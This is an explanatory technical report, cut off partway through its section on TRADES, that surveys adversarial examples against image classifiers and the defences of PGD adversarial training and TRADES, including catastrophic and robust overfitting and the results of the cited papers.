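# Adversarial training with PGD and TRADES, and its limits against feature-space and semantic attacks

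## What is an adversarial example, and what does a defence promise?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "truck", harder to fool. Since 2013 researchers have known that a faint, carefully computed change to a picture can make an otherwise accurate classifier choose the wrong class. In adversarial training, developers generate such altered pictures while the model is learning and teach it to label them correctly. The two standard forms are PGD adversarial training, named after the search procedure that produces the pictures (projected gradient descent), and TRADES, which adds a penalty for predictions that change when the picture changes slightly. Developers normally use both against changes that stay within a small limit at every pixel, but an attacker who recolours, rotates or restyles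 a picture does not keep to that limit.

This weakness remains after a decade of work on it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list known cases that include altered stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs. Security is only one reason to study the weakness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to crash self-driving cars, and they point to the value of worst-case testing. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it immediately.

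### From pixels to class scores

A digital image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which process the list in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up in many different combinations, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, write a network of k layers as a composition of functions:

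f(x) = fᵏ(fᵏ⁻¹( … f¹(x)))

The outputs of the inner layers are the network's activations, also known as deep features. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to textures and parts of objects. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and researchers call the predicted class's probability the model's confidence.

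At the start of training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. To improve them, the developer needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it shows which way and how fast the loss would move if that weight grew a little. Training consists of computing the gradient on a small batch of labelled images, moving every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this many thousands of times. Over the whole training set of N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the procedure looks for weights θ that solve

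min over θ of (1/N) Σ loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation trains a classifier by minimising its average loss over the training set. This average is an estimate of the risk, which is the expected loss over all the images the classifier might meet.

The experiments repeatedly use four image datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN contains small colour photographs of house-number digits, cropped from Google Street View. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels, so it can be written as a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution.

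### The first adversarial examples

An attacker can put the same machinery to a different use. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss; an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. If δ is the change to the image and Δ the collection of changes that the attacker may make, the attacker looks for

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran a search of this kind on image classifiers and called the results "adversarial examples". On ImageNet, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. The same altered picture also fooled networks that had a different architecture or had been trained on a different part of the training data, an effect now called transfer. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), who worked on computer security, reported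 a similar finding in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013. They used gradients to get inputs past several widely used kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and neural networks.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of deep networks, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum w·x of n input numbers, and an attacker may change each number by at most ε. The attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change increases the sum. If the weights have average absolute value m, the sum can grow by εmn, which increases with the size of the image even though ε is fixed. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε at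 8/255, or about 0.03, changing one number can shift the sum by only 0.03 times its weight, but changing all 3,072 can shift it by about 96 times m. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and his colleagues supposed that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99%. A quarter of the full range is a large change, but they argued that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank, so people can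 still read the digits. In their ImageNet demonstration, a much smaller change, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, altered the prediction of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

These results fit the linear account but do not prove that it is the full explanation. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, presents it as one hypothesis. The notes also point out that training by empirical risk minimisation aims for a low average loss on images drawn from the ordinary distribution, without accounting for an adversary. A model can therefore achieve a low average loss and still fail on deliberately chosen inputs.

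### Goals, knowledge and limits of the attacker

In this report, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. The true class must stay the same because if the alteration turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct. This is hard to check, since no formula gives the true class of an arbitrary image, so researchers mostly limit the distance between the altered input and the original instead. In the common formal definition, given by Carlini and colleagues, x′ is an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between x′ and x is at most ε. This assumes that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows.

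Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. A threat model specifies this, and normally covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where C is the classifier, y the true class and y\* the attacker's chosen class, an untargeted attack needs C(x′) ≠ y and a targeted one needs C(x′) = y\*. Security researchers sometimes call these error-generic and error-specific attacks, as in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field. Any successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is easier for the attacker and a harder test for a defence. Some settings call for a narrower goal. For example, the designer of a malware detector worries about malicious programs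 that pass as harmless, and much less about the reverse.

An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but may be able to submit images and see the output probabilities, or perhaps only the predicted label. A black-box attacker can also use transfer, building adversarial examples on a substitute model and trying them on the real one. A white-box attacker could find anything that a black-box attacker finds, so resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. Carlini and his co-authors adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that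 a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It also rejects artificial limits on computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attacks are equally successful.

The attacker's capabilities are what adversarial training is mainly about. The set of altered versions of an image that the threat model allows is the perturbation set, and on images researchers usually define it with one of two distances:

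- ℓ∞ distance: the largest change to any single colour value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- ℓ2 distance: the square root of the summed squared changes, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

The pixel limit ε is the largest distance allowed. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most networks rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 200 and blue at 4, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128 and green anywhere from 192 to 208. Blue may go up to 12 but down only to 0, because an image file cannot hold negative values. Attack programs enforce this by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, explains. The attacker may change every pixel at once and choose a different change for each.

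An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change across the whole image. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could move one colour value by half its range, or move every value in a CIFAR-10 image by a little over 2/255. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 would produce an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. The two distances therefore allow different sets of images, and a model that resists one set can fail on the other.

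A perturbation set can be defined without a pixel distance. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues mention sets of images that cause similar activations in a hidden layer of a network, and sets of small rotations and shifts of an image.

### Testing a defence and proving one

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Both are needed to judge a defence, because one that ruins performance on ordinary images may be worthless where attacks are rare. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly. One attack breaks 40 of the 95, and a second breaks 35, including ten that survived the first. Robust accuracy against the two attacks together is 45%, since the attacker may use whichever works on a given image.

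A model is robust on an image only if no member of the perturbation set fools it, and nobody can try them all. With 17 possible settings for most colour values, the set around a single CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ members. An attack searches this set and reports the worst point it finds. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed one means either that the model is robust there or that the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and another attack might lower it. In practice, this bound has often been far above the true value. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that other researchers had quickly overturned the claims of most proposed defences, usually with attacks better suited to the defence.

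Defences supported by such tests are called empirical defences, and they include PGD adversarial training and TRADES. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no member of the perturbation set changes the prediction. Silva and Najafirad explain the difference in terms of the highest loss that any allowed change could cause. An attack finds one allowed change, so the maximum loss is at least as high as the loss from that change. A certification method calculates an upper bound on the maximum loss, and if a loss that high would still mean a correct prediction, the image is safe. One such method, interval propagation, starts from the range of values that each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each activation could take. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score for the true class is higher than the highest possible score for every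 other class.

The ranges calculated for a proof are usually wider than the real ones, so the method fails to certify many images that are in fact safe. Designers also often have to build the network with certification in mind. Carlini and his co-authors judged in 2019 that the best empirical defences offered far higher estimated robustness than the best certified ones. They also noted that a certificate covers only the images someone has checked, not new ones.

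In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which established PGD adversarial training, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that if the loss is small for every allowed change, then no allowed attack can succeed. This is true by definition, but PGD training can't guarantee that the loss is small for every allowed change, because it only estimates the worst-case loss by searching for it. A low estimate is therefore evidence of robustness but not proof.

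Evidence and proofs of robustness apply only to the perturbation set in the threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5. Fooling the model with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 reveals something useful about its limits but does not break the defence, because such a change can have an ℓ2 size of more than 5 on a CIFAR-10 image, and the designers never claimed to withstand that. Similarly, a rotated or recoloured image that lies outside the pixel limit can show that the limit described the danger poorly, but it does not disprove the claim about changes inside the limit.

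## How does adversarial training with projected gradient descent work?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they stand. PGD adversarial training lowers a different average, in which each image counts with the highest loss that an attacker could cause inside the perturbation set. Over a training set of N images, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of (1/N) Σ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

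Mądry and colleagues built their 2017 paper around this min-max objective and traced problems of the same form back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. Training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the developer's problem, the outer minimum. The developer takes a batch of images, attacks each one using the model's current weights, updates the weights once on the altered images with their original labels, and repeats the process with the next batch. The attack has to run again after each update because an alteration that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

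### From one gradient step to many

FGSM, the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest way to approximate the inner maximum, because it needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

If the loss is linear, no other change within the ℓ∞ limit raises it more. The loss of a deep network is only roughly linear, though, and the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the perturbation set. PGD therefore takes several shorter steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write out the whole training loop. With a random start, the attack on one image runs as follows:

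1. Random start: draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Gradient: run x + δ through the network and compute the slope of the loss for every colour value.
3. Signed step: add α to each entry of δ where the slope is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Projection: set any entry above ε back to ε and any entry below −ε back to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete, then use x + δ for the weight update.

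Projection keeps the attack inside the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each value to its allowed range. Under an ℓ2 limit, it scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors set ε to 8/255, the step size α to 2/255 and the number of steps N to 7, so a value that starts at one edge of its range can move up to 14/255 across a range 16/255 wide.

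### A worked example

A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates both halves of the procedure. Its weights are w = (2, −1), and it predicts +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if w·x is negative. The image x = (0.5, 0.2) has true class y = +1. Its margin, y(w·x), is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a positive margin means the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−margin)), or 0.371 here.

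An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε lowers the first input by ε, which reduces the model's margin by 2ε, and raises the second by ε, which reduces it by another ε. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.8 − 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| ε | Worst image | Margin | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.371 | correct |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.474 | correct |
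| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 | wrong |

FGSM reaches the worst image in one step because the slope is the same everywhere. PGD takes four steps to reach it with ε = 0.3, α = 0.1 and a random start at δ = (0.05, −0.1). The first three steps give (−0.05, 0), (−0.15, 0.1) and (−0.25, 0.2). The fourth would give (−0.35, 0.3), but projection moves the first entry back to −0.3, so δ ends at (−0.3, 0.3).

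The weights are then updated by gradient descent on the loss at (0.2, 0.5). A step size of 1 changes them from (2, −1) to about (2.10, −0.74). The worst-case margin rises from −0.1 to 0.05, so no allowed change makes the new model misclassify this image, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.667. The update reduces the model's reliance on the second input, which the attacker could change by more than its original value.

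### Why the weight update usually works

The update treats δ as a constant, although the worst change to an image may depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as maxima, explains why this can be legitimate. If exactly one δ attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that δ. In the linear example, the worst-case margin is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Differentiating it at w = (2, −1) gives (0.5 − ε, 0.2 + ε), which is the altered image and also the gradient of the margin when δ is held fixed.

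Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Mądry and his colleagues acknowledge that ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest value in a patch, create kinks where the loss has no gradient, but they expect training almost never to land exactly on one. PGD also finds local maxima and may miss the global one. They argue that the update still makes progress against a smaller set of perturbations, within which the local maximum is the highest point. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, but that adversarial training seems to work in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

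A less obvious problem arises when several changes to an image tie for worst. Mądry and his colleagues concluded from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any one worst-case δ lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues later showed that such a step can raise it, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) extends this finding to language models. This can happen with the same two-input image when ε is 0.3 and the weights are (2, 0). The second input has no influence, so every change to it is equally bad and the worst-case margin is 0.4. If the attack returns (0.2, 0.5), the update raises both weights, the second more than the first. The attacker can now lower the second input instead of raising it, which brings the worst-case margin slightly below 0.4 and so increases the loss. Exact ties may be rare in a trained network, but many changes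 to an image can be almost equally bad.

Alternating between attack and training can also fail. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) studies a linear classifier whose inputs include many weak clues, each with an average value smaller than ε. The attacker can push a clue's average past zero, so that it points to the wrong class. A model trained fully on the altered data reverses the clue's weight, the attacker reverses the attack, and the weights never settle. In the paper's synthetic experiment, adversarial training gave perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, whereas putting the formula for the worst case directly into the loss produced a robust model. The theorem assumes that each side responds fully before the other moves, but in practice the developer makes only a small weight update between attacks.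 The result therefore shows a risk of the method but does not predict how a deep network will behave.

### How good is the search?

Adversarial training with PGD depends on the attack finding perturbations close to the worst case. Mądry and his colleagues tested this by taking five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the perturbations were nearly orthogonal to one another. Yet the final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

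From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find changes that raise the loss much more than PGD's do. If so, training against PGD would protect against all such attackers. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a proof of security may assume that the attacker has limited computing power.

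The evidence is narrower than the conjecture because it comes from only ten images. Every run also used the same search, so the results would not include a high but isolated maximum that PGD rarely reaches, as the paper acknowledges. Small differences in loss can also decide whether an image near the boundary between two classes is misclassified. In the paper's MNIST tests, increasing the number of random starts from one to 20 lowered robust accuracy under 100-step PGD from 91.8% to 89.3%.

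### Network size and the original results

A robust classifier must put each training image and the whole perturbation set around it on the correct side of a boundary, which may need to be much more complicated than an ordinary classifier's. To test whether larger networks are more robust, Mądry and his co-authors started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Some of the small networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. As size increased, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

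"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a residual network, a common design for image classification, with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, separately on ordinary images, FGSM examples and PGD examples.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
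| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Widening the PGD-trained network raised its accuracy by almost eight points on clean images and by two under attack. The choice of training attack mattered far more. Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, but misclassified every image under PGD. The paper attributes this to FGSM producing a very restricted set of examples, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to other adversarial examples.

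Their main MNIST model used ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was trained against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01. It reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, 100-step PGD with 20 random starts. FGSM had reduced the accuracy of the same kind of network to 6.4% when it was trained normally. The robust model's first layer may explain why MNIST was comparatively easy. Only three of its 32 filters were active, and each cut off pixel values below a threshold, so a change that leaves a dark pixel below the threshold has no effect. But when they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

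CIFAR-10 has no such near-binary pixels, and the wide PGD-trained network achieved the best result there, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" called this result significant "but still far from satisfactory". Later attacks somewhat lowered both the MNIST and the CIFAR-10 figures.

### The cost of the inner loop

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient. With seven steps, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary training. Wong and his colleagues cite a time of almost 83 hours for the original CIFAR-10 training. They cut PGD training to 69 minutes with general speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls, but the PGD steps still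 took up most of the computation.

"Free" adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights. It repeats this several times on the same batch and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data. Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, which takes two forward-backward passes per batch, and changed only the starting point, from the original image to a random point in the perturbation set. With a step of 10/255, training took 12 minutes and gave 46.1% robust accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. They described this as equally effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.8% reported for PGD training in 2017. However, their own accelerated PGD model reached 50.7% under the same attack, more than four points higher.

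### Catastrophic overfitting

Without the random start, the same FGSM training ended with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Training with a random start but a step of 16/255, large enough to push every value to the edge of its range, also ended with zero robust accuracy. Wong and his colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting. The model still resists the one-step attack used in training but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD.

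Catastrophic overfitting can happen within one epoch, or pass through the training data. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a plain FGSM model on CIFAR-10 and saw robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% in that time. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, robust accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A developer who watched only clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going well. Robust accuracy measured with a weak three-step PGD attack even rose to 86% during the collapse. This is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients misdirect attacks and make the model look more robust than it is.

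Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained a model with FGSM at a limit of 8/255 and, after it collapsed, tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The model had learned to handle changes near the size it saw in training but was vulnerable to smaller ones, which a multi-step attack can find. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a related warning sign, the appearance of "abnormal" examples that the attack was supposed to make harder but that the classifier gets right. Training on them further distorts the boundary between classes and produces more of them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a planted backdoor, because the model responds to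 a pattern in the attack instead of the content of the image.

Pan's explanation concerns the weights. He moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent does little to bring the weights back. These explanations are compatible, but none is conclusive, and Teymourian and colleagues still describe a full understanding as elusive.

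Random starts delay collapse more than they prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), found that they fail at larger values of ε. They argue that random starts help by making the perturbation smaller on average, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate, rather than by making the examples more varied. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in a longer CIFAR-10 run, a random start delayed collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. A collapsed model can still recover. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that even FGSM without a random start produced a robust model when training switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse.

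Newer remedies use larger random noise, penalise a loss that bends too sharply near the image, or adapt the step size. SORA adapts the step size by comparing the gradient used to build the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which training computes anyway, and shortening the next steps when the two disagree. In one run, this comparison gave a warning about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, but Pan calculates that no collapses in four runs is still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the average drifts along with the weights.

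*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, data and training schedule. Its main measure was robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the standard test. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.5% and took 7,027 seconds, while the best one-step methods scored about 50% in 2,600 to 2,900 seconds. One-step training can therefore nearly match PGD training in less than half the time, at least for a small network and a perturbation limit of 8/255. But one-step methods are not always reliable. ELLE averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, and NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, one of the leading methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

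### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training too long with full PGD can make a model less robust on new images, whereas longer training in ordinary deep learning usually doesn't make a model worse on them. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images continued to fall. They named this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it develops gradually and does not depend on a weak training attack. The model learns to resist strong attacks on the training images, but that resistance carries over less and less to new ones.

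| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The same decline appeared under ℓ2 limits, where it was smaller on the three small datasets and larger on ImageNet. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor a change in network size prevented it. The best remedy was early stopping, which means testing the model on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that did best. Penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images were no better. Adding unlabelled images was the only method that sometimes beat early stopping, but its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

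With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published result of TRADES, which also came from an early checkpoint. Rice and her colleagues concluded that early stopping could account for the gains of almost every recent improvement on PGD training. Their peak figures slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because they chose the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

Averaging the weights over the course of training has since become a common addition. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. The benchmark kept the best checkpoint for every method, so this gain in robustness is in addition to any from checkpoint selection.

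A more ambitious proposal changes the training objective. In the standard min-max problem, attacker and developer share one loss, and the attacker can raise it without causing a misclassification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's, while the developer still minimises an ordinary training loss. The paper claims that this eliminates robust overfitting in its experiments, though elsewhere it says only that the method mitigates it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists the gap between robust performance on training and test images as a persistent challenge, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

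## What does TRADES change, and is the trade-off it names real?

PGD adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, by almost eight points in Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network. The pixel limit is the method's only setting for how much accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) to provide a separate setting. TRADES is based on a way of splitting robust error, the share of images the model misclassifies after some allowed change (100% minus robust accuracy).

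### Natural error and boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the model misclassifies without any alteration. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches from one class to another. No image counts towards both, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

With two classes, the model computes a score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so it is right when f(x)·y is above zero, where y is the correct label. Robust error includes every image for which some x′ in the perturbation set has f(x′)·y ≤ 0. An unaltered image belongs to its own perturbation set, so robust error includes every image the model misclassifies without any perturbation. For any other image in the robust error, f(x)·y is positive but f(x′)·y is not, so the decision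 boundary lies between x and x′ or passes through x′.

The wide PGD-trained network has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack are on images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

Zhang and his colleagues use a toy distribution to show that lowering one error can raise the other. The input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They divide the range into intervals of width ε and alternate the labels, so with ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are labelled −1, numbers from 0.1 to 0.2 are labelled +1, and so on. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, labels every interval correctly. But every number is within ε of a neighbouring interval, so an attacker can always change the prediction. A classifier that always outputs +1 is wrong half the time,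 but attacks can't increase its error.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The example is an imperfect model of images because an attacker who moves 0.05 to 0.15 changes the true label, while a change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image is supposed to preserve it.

### From counting errors to a loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly. Each is a count of images, and a small change to the weights usually leaves a count exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore minimise a smoother surrogate loss φ. Zhang and his colleagues require φ to be classification-calibrated, which roughly means that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors. The logistic loss qualifies, as does the hinge loss used in support vector machines.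 For such losses they prove that

robust error − R\* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess clean loss) + average of max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

Here R\* is the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve, the excess clean loss is how far the surrogate loss on unaltered images is above its minimum, ψ⁻¹ is an increasing function that depends on φ, and λ is any positive number. The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If an allowed change flips the sign of the score, f(x)·f(x′) is negative and φ is at least 1, so each such image adds at least as much to the bound as to the error count. A model must therefore have a robust error near R\* if its clean loss is near the minimum and its scores keep their sign by a wide margin under every allowed change.

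Zhang and his colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for some distribution and classifier the two sides are almost equal. No smaller bound of this form can hold for every distribution, but the bound may still be loose on a particular dataset. They checked it on a model that separates handwritten 1s from 3s. With λ = 2, the two sides differed by 0.0067 and the robust error was about 0.0057, so the bound was more than twice the robust error.

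This theory covers only two classes. For CIFAR-10, which has ten, Zhang and his colleagues replace φ with cross-entropy, drop ψ⁻¹, relying on λ to compensate, and approximate the maximum with PGD. They call the result heuristic, so the theorem motivates TRADES on CIFAR-10 but does not provide a guarantee for it. PGD adversarial training, which minimizes the worst case of a convex loss, has a theoretical gap too. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, nearly minimizing such a loss gives no useful guarantee of nearly minimal robust error.

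### The algorithm

TRADES looks for weights that minimise the average over the training images of

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where f(x) now stands for the model's class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the model gives class i a probability of pᵢ on the clean image and qᵢ on the altered one, the divergence is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two predictions agree. The weight 1/λ sets the price of disagreement, and Teymourian and colleagues give 6 as the recommended value on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as the cross-entropy between the two predictions. This differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that depends on the clean prediction alone, so an attack on either finds the same x′.

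For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the model's predictions on the clean images.
2. Start each x′ at x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Run K steps of PGD on x′, with the divergence in place of the ordinary loss.
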